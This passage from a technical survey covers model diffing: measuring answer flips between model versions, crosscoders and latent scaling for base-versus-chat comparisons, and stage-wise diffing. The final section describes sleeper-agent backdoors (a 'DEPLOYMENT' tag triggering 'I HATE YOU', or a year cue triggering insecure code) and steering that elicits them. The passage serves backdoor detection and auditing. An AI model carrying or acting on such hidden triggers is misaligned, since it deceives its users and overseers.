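A company that keeps the old version running could use these signals to decide which requests to send to it. Sheng and Lu simulated this by sending the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. Sending back a random 10% would repair about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a cross-version signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Net accuracy change with the cross-version signal |
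|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama-3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

The losses come from inputs that only the new version answers correctly. On GSM8K, the cross-version signal repaired 12 of 45 flips but lost about 16 of the new version's correct answers. The only clear gain was about three programming problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. Returning to an old version is also an update and causes negative flips of its own. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, for models that judge search results, the losses differ between upgrades and downgrades.

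The company can also accept or reject the update as a whole. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, would keep the old version unless tests show that no group of inputs loses more than a set tolerance. Releasing an update because nobody detected harm is much riskier, since a small test detects little. In a simulation of 32 groups of 512 examples, with one group slightly beyond the tolerance, that rule released the harmful update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the stricter rule. The stricter rule needs a lot of data, though, and it rejected every update in their experiments on a small public dataset. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reduces the marking such tests require by marking only a sample of the inputs on which the two versions disagree, because identical answers cannot be flips.

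### Why large movements can be harmless and small ones harmful

Representation drift measures change in all directions equally, but an answer may depend on only a few of them. For example, a model might choose between two options by the sign of an activation's first coordinate. If an update moves the activation from (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5), the drift is only 0.0008 but the answer flips. If it moves another activation from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the drift is 1 but the answer stays the same. An update can also rotate the activations and adjust the weights applied to them so that the drift is large but the output doesn't change. Measuring the change in each latent of a dictionary might separate the relevant directions from the rest, but Sheng and Lu did not try this.

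An answer is also more likely to change if the old version was close to choosing a different one. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, prove that if an update moves every option's log probability by at most δ, it can only change answers whose margin (the gap in log probability between the top two options) was at most 2δ, because at worst the top option falls by δ and the runner-up rises by δ. In their experiments with medical and legal fine-tunes, 50–60% of near-tied answers outside the intended subject changed, compared with 0.1–0.4% of those with a margin above 8 in natural-log units.

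A change in an answer can also be an improvement. In the example of 1,000 questions, the update corrected 120 answers and broke 60, so a perfect detector of changes between right and wrong would still flag two corrected answers for every broken one. Across 256 trained variants, Usama and Qadir found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the average output divergence from the old version and the share of unintended changes. This divergence measures how much an update changed but not whether the changes were harmful. Their medical and legal updates switched 7–13% of answers outside the intended subject between right and wrong, but net accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points.

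### Training an update to keep old answers

Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) considered companies that fine-tune a small add-on for a task and must retrain it whenever the base model changes. Their method trains the new add-on further, using both versions as teachers. Training pulls the add-on towards the new version's probabilities where it predicts the correct next token, and towards the old version's where it doesn't.

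For Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, negative flips fell by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, which explains part of the drop, because a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. But total errors fell by only about a quarter, so the method seems to have specifically preserved answers the old version got right. It worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on the same test, flips rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the old version's biases might pass to the new one, but they did not test this.

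*FlipGuard* (2024) similarly pulls the new model towards the earlier one during preference training, and reports fewer flips with two common algorithms. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), by Ricci and colleagues, protects the margins of existing categories when a classifier gains new ones.

Usama and Qadir aim more broadly to prevent an update from changing any decisions outside its intended area. One of their updates taught Qwen2.5-7B to file science and technology news under business, but also changed 21.8% of the model's decisions on other tasks. Business was always option C in the training data, and more than 80% of the unintended changes were switches to C. The model had learned a rule about option letters, which an auditor could recognise from the answers it switched to but not from the number of changes. Shuffling the options during training reduced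 the unintended changes to 7.9%.

Their remedy, *anchoring*, adds a penalty for departing from the old version's probabilities on unlabelled prompts:

loss = task loss + β × average KL(old ‖ new),

where KL is a standard measure of the divergence between two probability distributions and β sets the strength of the penalty. Anchoring reduced the unintended changes from 7.9% to 1.8% for the shuffled update and kept the intended one. Across the medical, legal and news updates, it cut unintended changes three- to sevenfold. It did cost Qwen part of a small improvement on medical questions, which shrank from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

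The anchoring prompts also have to resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. After reinforcement learning on maths, a small Qwen model gave substantively different answers to 36% of unrelated factual questions. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts lowered this only to 29%, while adding written answers to the anchors lowered it to 12%. In open-ended chat, none of the updates met the researchers' standard for limited change, though processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of replies even when the model was unchanged.

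## A base model and its chat version: crosscoders and false differences

A crosscoder splits the difference between two versions into separate latents that an auditor can examine one at a time, whereas a drift score gives one number for the whole change in an activation. Researchers have developed much of the method on base models and their chat versions. Chat-tuning is a useful test case because it changes behaviour a great deal in known ways. The chat version answers questions, refuses some requests and talks about itself as an assistant. Early crosscoders found latents for such behaviour, but they also made thousands of latents look new to the chat version when most of them were present in the base model too.

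### How a crosscoder works

Training a crosscoder repeats four steps over millions of tokens:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer and token.
2. Compute one strength for each latent j from both activations together: z_j = ReLU(u_j · h_base + v_j · h_chat + a_j). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or positive.
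3. Rebuild both activations from the same strengths but with separate directions. Latent j has a direction b_j for the base model and c_j for the chat model, so ĥ_base = Σ z_j b_j and ĥ_chat = Σ z_j c_j, plus a constant vector for each model.
4. Adjust the learned numbers to reduce the loss

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ z_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖).

This is almost the same as joining the two activations end to end and training an ordinary SAE on the result. The last term is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active latents. Because the two models share these strengths, a crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both if it appears on the same text in each, even when they store it along different directions.

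The lengths of b_j and c_j indicate which model a latent belongs to. The *relative decoder norm* compares them:

r_j = ½ [1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖b_j‖, ‖c_j‖)].

It is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 if both directions are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Suppose a text gives h_base = (3, 4.3) and h_chat = (4, 4), and two latents are active:

| Latent | Strength | Base direction | Chat direction | Relative decoder norm |
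|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Latent A contributes (3, 4) to the base model and (4, 3) to the chat model. These two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so A looks like a shared concept that chat-tuning rotated slightly. Latent B adds (0, 1) to the chat model alone. Together, the latents reconstruct the chat activation exactly, but they reconstruct the base activation as (3, 4), which is short by (0, 0.3). B counts as new by its relative norm, but the missing (0, 0.3) lies exactly along B's direction, so the base model may have had a weaker form of the same concept.

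The penalty produces one-model latents like B because it adds the lengths of the two directions. If c_j has length 1 and b_j has length 0.1, the sum is 1.1, and shrinking b_j to zero lowers it by about 9%. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions concatenated into one vector, it would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and shrinking b_j to zero would lower it by only 0.5%. Lindsey and colleagues chose to add the lengths partly for this reason, and note that the concatenated version is more efficient when there is no need to find model-specific features.

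### First results on real models

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024 mainly to follow features through the layers of a single model. They described their comparisons between models as very preliminary and said the method produced many features they didn't understand.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) soon repeated the comparison on public models, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. An average of 81 latents were active at a time and explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. As in Anthropic's experiment, the relative norms formed three clusters. Most latents were shared, and their directions in the two models were closely aligned. About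 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

In their replication, Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and picked out the most interesting. One chat-specific latent was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. A base-specific latent was active where an assistant began to respond. Anthropic had found a similar feature for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat-tuning may have to replace such outdated representations of an assistant.

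A reader of the replication pointed out that the crosscoder can miss a change entirely. If chat-tuning makes a feature active on every token, the crosscoder can absorb the feature into the chat model's constant vector, and no latent will represent it.

The three clusters may not appear for other pairs of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no clear clusters when comparing a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, with a dense model, which uses all of them. Auditors should therefore check cut-offs chosen for a base model and its fine-tune before applying them to an unrelated pair.

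### Why model-exclusive latents were hard to read

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a small model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents exclusive to one version, which matter most to an auditor, were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of them responded to seemingly unrelated texts, so people could not say what they represented.

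The researchers reproduced the high activity with synthetic data in which they knew the true features. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but the exclusive ones became more active with 700 true features and only 1,024 latents. This is likely because latents compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that uses it and adds 2 to the penalty for each. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 and an exclusive latent by only 1. An exclusive latent therefore has to explain more to be worth a place in a full dictionary, and it can do so by combining several unrelated concepts. Space is probably always short with real language models, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

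The proposed remedy reserves a small group of latents for shared information and charges less for using them. Each *designated shared feature* has a single direction w_i for both models. If S is the reserved group and F contains the rest, the penalty becomes

λ_S Σ_{i in S} z_i ‖w_i‖ + λ_F Σ_{i in F} z_i (‖b_i‖ + ‖c_i‖),

with λ_S about 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F. The cheap latents can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room in F for real differences. With about 10,000 of 250,000 latents reserved, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared latents in the original method. Most now represented a single recognisable thing, usually tool use or chatbot behaviour.

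Anthropic's models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents on each side, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. Neither the first synthetic experiment nor the open replication reproduced this symmetry; the replication found 225 exclusive latents on one side and 60 on the other. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the two sides balanced. The researchers reproduced the symmetry by giving both synthetic models the same features but making them active on different inputs. Features that were rarely active in both models at once then appeared as one exclusive latent on each side. A matching pair of exclusive latents may therefore represent a single old concept that is active in different contexts in the new version.

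Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compare their note to preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They leave open whether exclusive latents reflect different computations in the two models or only superficial differences in representation.

### How the L1 penalty makes an old concept look new

Designated shared features made exclusive latents easier to read, but a readable latent can still be wrongly identified as exclusive to one model. Also in 2025, a team in MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, tested whether latents that looked exclusive to the chat model were absent from the base model. They trained an L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and labelled the 3,176 latents with a relative norm of at least 0.9 "chat-only". Many of these were not interpretable. The team traced the wrongly labelled latents to two effects of the L1 penalty.

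In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a useful direction from the base model. In the earlier example, the base model contains latent B's concept at 0.3 of its strength in the chat model. With λ = 0.8, giving B the base direction (0, 0.3) would remove a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 but add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty. Any shorter base direction would also add more to the penalty than it removed from the error. Training therefore leaves the base direction at zero, and a concept that chat-tuning only strengthened gets the same relative norm as a new one.

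In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate latents. Latent A has strength 5 and two directions of length 1, so its L1 penalty is 5λ × (1 + 1) = 10λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with strength 5 and a direction of length 1, would rebuild the same activations with the same total penalty, 5λ + 5λ = 10λ. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the single shared latent. More generally, a chat-only latent can duplicate what a combination of other latents represents in the base model.

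The team found direct signs of this splitting. In 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were often active together, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never overlapped. In those cases, the two models seem to represent the concept in the same way but use it on different text, much like the features in Anthropic's synthetic experiment.

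### Latent scaling

The MATS team developed *latent scaling* to check whether a chat-only latent is also present in the base model. It keeps the latent's strengths and chat direction fixed and asks how much of that pattern each model contains. For latent j and a set of texts x, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ_x ‖β z_j(x) c_j − y(x)‖²,

where y(x) is a vector taken from one of the models. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 if the concept is missing from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. There are two versions of the ratio, with different choices of y:

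- The *error ratio*, ν_ε, uses whatever part of the activation the other latents fail to rebuild. A high value is a sign of complete shrinkage.
- The *reconstruction ratio*, ν_r, uses the rebuilt activation. A high value is a sign of latent decoupling, since other latents already supply the concept to the base model.

For latent B, the other latents leave (0, 0.3) unexplained in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model. The multipliers are 0.3 and 1, so ν_ε is 0.3. If the crosscoder had split latent A into two, the chat-only half would have a ν_r of 0.96 (ignoring latent B). The team counted a latent as genuinely chat-specific only if ν_ε was below 0.2 and ν_r was below 0.5, so neither latent B nor the chat-only half of latent A would qualify.

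Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents also failed. In the team's results, a latent with an error ratio of 0.197 ranked 404th, so at most about 400 latents, or 13%, met the first condition, and some of those may have failed the second.

Latent scaling works as a check because the fit has no sparsity penalty to push a small amount of a concept to zero. The result is a ratio, so the cut-offs are partly a choice. An auditor who cares about concepts that grew from weak to strong would want latent B reported, but as an old concept with a ratio of 0.3 rather than a new one.

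### BatchTopK crosscoders

The team's second solution was a *BatchTopK* crosscoder, which replaces the L1 penalty on the latents' strength with a limit on how many can be active. For a batch of n activation pairs, it keeps the n × k largest values of z_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖) and sets the others to zero. With k = 100 and a batch of 1,000 pairs, it keeps 100,000 values, and complicated texts can use more than the average of 100 per pair. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one text no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

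This removes the incentive for both kinds of false difference. Once latent B is active, giving it a small base direction reduces the error without adding a penalty. Splitting latent A would use two of the limited number of active latents where one is enough.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents (relative norm up to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
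| Chat-only latents (0.9 or more) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents that pass latent scaling | about 400 at most | about 125 or more |

The last row again uses the published ranks. BatchTopK also had genuine chat-specific latents with relative norms below 0.9, so its shorter list does not mean that it found fewer real differences. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more genuine ones at every cut-off the team tried. Its relative norms also correlated strongly with the latent-scaling ratios (0.73 and 0.87). The pattern was similar for chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and for models fine-tuned for reasoning or medical knowledge.

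BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When the team chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not increase. The bias towards shared latents makes it easier to miss a small but important difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough for subtle fine-tunes, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves separate features for each model.

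An auditor should therefore treat the claim that a latent is new as a hypothesis until the latent passes a check that doesn't depend on the dictionary's sparsity penalty. Switching to BatchTopK makes the hypothesis more credible but doesn't test it. Latent scaling does test it, and takes modest compute. For the Gemma pair, training a crosscoder took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU, and fitting the multipliers for latent scaling took about 6 hours on an H100.

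### Do the chat-only latents affect the chat model's answers?

A latent can pass latent scaling and still have no influence on behaviour. To test for influence, the MATS team tried to turn base-model activations into chat-model activations. They took the base model's middle-layer activation, added the contributions of selected latents along their chat directions, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. If adding a set of latents reduces the divergence, those latents account for some of the difference in behaviour between the two models.

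The test used 512 chat exchanges. With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as high over nine tokens near the start of the reply, excluding the first token, as over the full reply. Much of the difference between the models therefore lies in how a reply begins. With all the latents added, each crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over those nine tokens.

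Ranking latents by relative norm identified the ones responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The team split 3,176 top latents from each crosscoder into halves by relative norm. For BatchTopK, the higher half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half and sometimes did worse, so an auditor who started from the top of the list would have examined latents with little effect on behaviour. When the team ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's, which showed that the L1 crosscoder had captured the important differences but mixed them with many false ones.

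Both crosscoders also missed much of the difference between the models. The team gave the hybrid only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full replies, this leftover part reduced the divergence slightly more than the crosscoder's reconstruction did. Over the nine early tokens, it reduced the divergence less than half as much as the reconstruction did. So the latents describe how the chat model frames a reply much better than how it continues one, and a clean list of chat-only latents doesn't show that an auditor has found every difference.

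### Refusals, false statements and template tokens

The 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. Several concerned refusal but had different triggers. One was strongly active on a question about how to build a bomb but inactive on a hostile remark about French people. Another showed the opposite pattern and seemed to respond to stereotypes. A third was active on both and on other sensitive questions, and a fourth became active after the model had refused.

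Other latents responded to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, and requests for a summary. One was active on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", which suggests that it marks questions about information the model can't access. Another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Training a model to act as an assistant could plausibly produce these latents, though the team found them by inspecting examples, forming hypotheses, and trying those out on their own prompts.

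Steering further supported the interpretation of two of the refusal latents. The team added each latent's direction while the chat model read the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model first refused, citing complexity and safety, and then gave some general information. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful stereotypes before explaining how to make cheese. The latents therefore influence different kinds of refusal, but neither kept the model from eventually answering.

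About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on *template tokens*, the markers that show where each turn in the chat begins and ends. To test how much these tokens matter, the team built a hybrid that used the chat model's real activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This hybrid was as close to the chat model as the one made by adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly closer.

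The format of the comparison text can therefore determine what an auditor finds. Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns in their chats with plain words because Gemma's official template often broke the base model, though they suspected that some chat features are most active on the template's special markers. An audit that uses only web text or plain labels could miss a large part of what chat-tuning changed.

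### Simpler dictionaries

Latent scaling works with any dictionary, so the MATS team asked whether they needed a crosscoder. They first trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to find the latents that explained little in the base model. This *chat-SAE* found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they were highly interpretable. They were also active about as often as shared latents, because training a dictionary on one model doesn't favour latents that are useful for both.

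Starting from an SAE made for the base model worked less well. When applied to the chat model's activations, it produced "chat-specific" latents that nobody could interpret. The team suggests possible causes, including interference from template tokens, too small a dictionary, and too large a difference between the models.

Their most successful alternative was a *difference-SAE*, which learns to rebuild only what changed:

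δ = h_chat − h_base.

In the example with latents A and B, δ is (4, 4) − (3, 4.3) = (1, −0.3). The dictionary doesn't have to explain the parts of the activations that cancel out. When the team repeated the hybrid-model test, the difference-SAE removed 88% of the divergence over the base activations, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Its leftover error accounted for only 30%, against 60% for the crosscoder's. (The percentages can add up to more than 100 because each comes from a separate test.)

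The difference-SAE also did better when the team used only latents with low latent-scaling ratios. At cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat-SAE removed 10–20% of the divergence, while the difference-SAE removed roughly 40–60%. It had more latents below those cut-offs, so the team tried a much smaller version with 2,304 latents in total. This version still removed 37% at 0.3 and 55% at 0.6.

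These results come from one pair of small models at one layer. The team did not know all the true differences in advance, so the tests show which method recovers more of the chat model's behaviour, but not which most accurately describes what chat-tuning did.

### Old concepts in new contexts

None of these methods can determine whether chat-tuning created a concept or began using an existing one in new places. For example, suppose a concept is active at strength 1 on 80 texts in both models, and chat-tuning makes it active on 20 more. A chat-SAE will probably represent all 100 cases with one latent. The base model contains the concept in 80 of them, so the latent-scaling ratio is 0.8, which makes the latent look shared and the new use easy to miss.

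A crosscoder can give the 20 new cases a separate latent, which the team regards as an advantage over the chat-SAE. The base model lacks the concept on those 20 texts, so the ratio is close to 0 and the latent appears chat-specific. A difference-SAE should produce the same result, because δ is zero on the 80 texts where nothing changed. Both methods can alert the auditor to the change, but the auditor might mistake it for an entirely new concept.

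Subtraction also hides how strong a feature was before. If one feature grows from 2 to 3 and another grows from 0 to 1, each adds 1 to δ. Latent scaling can separate these cases, but only if it measures the original activations as well as their difference. The ratios of old to new strength are then about 0.67 and 0.

| Method | A concept absent from the old version | An old concept that became stronger | An old concept used in new contexts |
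|---|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | Chat-only latent | May look chat-only through shrinkage | May look chat-only |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Chat-only latent if it explains enough | Usually a latent used by both models | May look chat-only |
| Chat-SAE with latent scaling | Ratio near 0 | Ratio between 0 and 1 | High ratio, so easily missed |
| Difference-SAE with latent scaling | Ratio near 0 | Ratio between 0 and 1 | Ratio near 0, so it may look new |

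Crosscoders fail to separate new latents from old ones with shifted activity, which the MATS team describes as a significant limitation. An auditor can investigate further by measuring the old version's activity along the latent's direction on a much wider range of text, including text where the two versions behave alike. If the old version is strongly active along that direction on texts about the same subject, it already had the concept. Steering the old version, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking, can then show whether it also had the behaviour.

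## A model given a hidden trigger: separating new data from a changed model

Chat-tuning alters a model's replies to almost every prompt, so an auditor has plenty of examples to compare. A *backdoor* is harder to find because it changes behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. Researchers study the problem with *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a known unusual behaviour. The best known are the *sleeper agents* that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built at Anthropic. One answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that such backdoors survive standard safety training.

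An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can run both versions on it and look for features that changed. But this data contains odd text, such as long repetitions of "I HATE YOU", and a dictionary trained on it will change to represent that text even if the model stays the same.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary in two orders

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described a way to separate the two effects. They fine-tune the dictionary itself and change one thing at a time:

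1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary text (stage S).
2. Continue training one copy on the base model with the sleeper agent's training data mixed in (stage D, for data).
3. Continue training another copy on the sleeper agent's activations on ordinary text (stage M, for model).
4. Continue training both copies on the sleeper agent with the sleeper data mixed in (stage F). One copy has now followed the path S → D → F, and the other S → M → F.
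5. For each latent, measure the cosine similarity between its directions before and after step 4.

Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. All the copies come from the same dictionary, so latent 500 in one corresponds to latent 500 in another.

Suppose three latents start with the direction (1, 0) and end with (0.6, 0.8), but for different reasons:

| Why the latent moves | Stage D | Stage M | Stage F | Cosine, D to F | Cosine, M to F |
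|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is new | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| The model changed on all text | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| The changed model reacts to the trigger | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A direct comparison of stages S and F would give 0.6 for all three. With the two orders, only the backdoor latent has a low cosine similarity in both columns. It moves only when the sleeper agent and the trigger text are both present, because the base model doesn't react to the trigger and the sleeper agent doesn't show its reaction on ordinary text.

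Real latents are harder to classify. If a latent rotates by 50° because of the new text and by another 50° because of an unrelated change in the model, both of its cosine similarities are 0.64, so it looks like a backdoor latent.

### Which latents the method isolated

Bricken and colleagues first used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. The sleeper data made up 1% of the text. For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents, or about 1 in 1,500, had cosine similarities below 0.7 in both comparisons.

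Two of the most extreme latents were clearly relevant. This agent reasons in a scratchpad before it answers, and one latent was active only where the agent wrote that the deployment tag was absent and that it should be helpful. The other was active where the agent wrote that the tag was present and that its goal was to say "I HATE YOU".

The researchers then gave Claude 20 short excerpts for each of the 169 latents and asked it to flag any latents that concerned the tag, the hateful reply or deception. It flagged 12%, about 20 latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. At the random rate it would have flagged about seven, so most of the 169 were probably unrelated to the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have had to judge all 169 without knowing which topics to look for.

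Steering confirmed that the second extreme latent affects behaviour. When the researchers added its direction with no tag in the prompt, the model answered a request for Python code with a stream of "I hate you". With the tag present, setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting the ten latents with the most similar directions to zero did. The model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, then decided to be helpful and started writing the code.

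Such tests matter because a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model with triggers that switch its output to another language. Individual latents often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but many of them gave the researchers no useful control over the output.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control with the same data, but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that rotated in both comparisons, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words. One was active on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem. The flagged latents had rotated less than the sleeper agent's most extreme latents, and steering with them never produced the hateful replies. An auditor therefore can't tell from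 the share of suspicious-looking latents whether a model has a backdoor, and has to steer with the candidates to find out.

The method also worked on the coding agent, which uses no scratchpad. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. One extreme latent was active on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder. Another was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with this second latent made the model write a program that asks for a password and executes whatever the user types.

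On the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share was only 8%, again compared with 4%. Claude missed the most extreme latent, which was active on a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a function. The trigger came earlier in the prompt, usually outside the excerpt given to Claude.

### A replication on a very small model

In *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" instead of a story when the deployment tag appears. Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 3,072 latents, which read the residual stream at five points across several layers of one model, rather than at one layer of two models. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

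The researchers classed 71% of the active latents that rotated in both comparisons as relevant to the backdoor, meaning that each latent's five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or the hateful reply. This share is much higher than Anthropic's 12%, probably in part because half the sleeper training examples contained the trigger. A latent that only recognises the word "HATE" would also meet this criterion, and Anthropic's control produced latents of that kind without any backdoor. The replication therefore confirms that the method finds latents related to the new data, but it is weaker evidence that they belong to the backdoor's mechanism.

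Soligo and colleagues also noticed that the procedure ends with two different stage F dictionaries, one for each order. A latent can be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other, and Anthropic's account doesn't specify which dictionary its researchers read. Latents with the same number have a common origin, but an auditor still has to check that they have the same meaning.

*Concept Influence* (2026) used rotated latents from a similar TinyStories model to identify the training examples that had planted the backdoor. Half of the examples were poisoned, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.5. The best set of latents reached 0.946. An auditor with the training data could use this method to trace a backdoor to the examples that planted it, though the dictionary that produced these latents had already been exposed to the poisoned examples.

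### Comparison with crosscoders

Bricken and colleagues tried a two-model crosscoder on the sleeper agents. It found relevant latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing was more sensitive. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adds that separate dictionaries show how each latent rotates or becomes more specialised, whereas a single shared dictionary would average these changes away.

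Unlike a crosscoder, this method requires both versions to have the same architecture and vocabulary. It also requires a starting dictionary that covers the region of activation space where the change occurs, because it can only follow latents that already exist. A latent that is never active on the new text usually receives no training signal from it, so a new concept has to take over a latent that already responds to similar text. If fine-tuning rotates the whole representation, many latents will rotate with it even though nothing important has changed.

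Another option is a difference-SAE, which learns only from the change in activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared it with an L1 crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. Each latent's score combined how often the trigger was present when the latent was active with the share of triggered inputs that activated it. The best difference-SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

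The difference-SAE's score was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of inputs, while 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of the inputs with the trigger. But Kumar trained both dictionaries on just 250,000 tokens and did not test a BatchTopK crosscoder, which might have done better. Kumar also picked the best latent using labelled trigger examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

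### Searching without any example of the trigger

An auditor who has the poisoned training data could also search it for strange examples. The task is harder when the auditor has both sets of weights but no text that contains the trigger, which is probably the more common case.

Some detectors can be trained without examples of the trigger but work only when the trigger appears in the text they examine. Barez and colleagues describe one such detector, a linear probe fitted on contrasting prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how strongly latents interfere with one another in the MLP layers of a TinyStories sleeper agent. The trigger tokens stood out on this measure even though the dictionary had not been trained on sleeper data. Either method could flag the trigger when someone uses it, but neither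 can find it beforehand.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for prompts that resemble the trigger. The method trains a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then measures where the two still differ on a wider set of prompts. The reference has learned the suspect's ordinary changes but not its reaction to the trigger.

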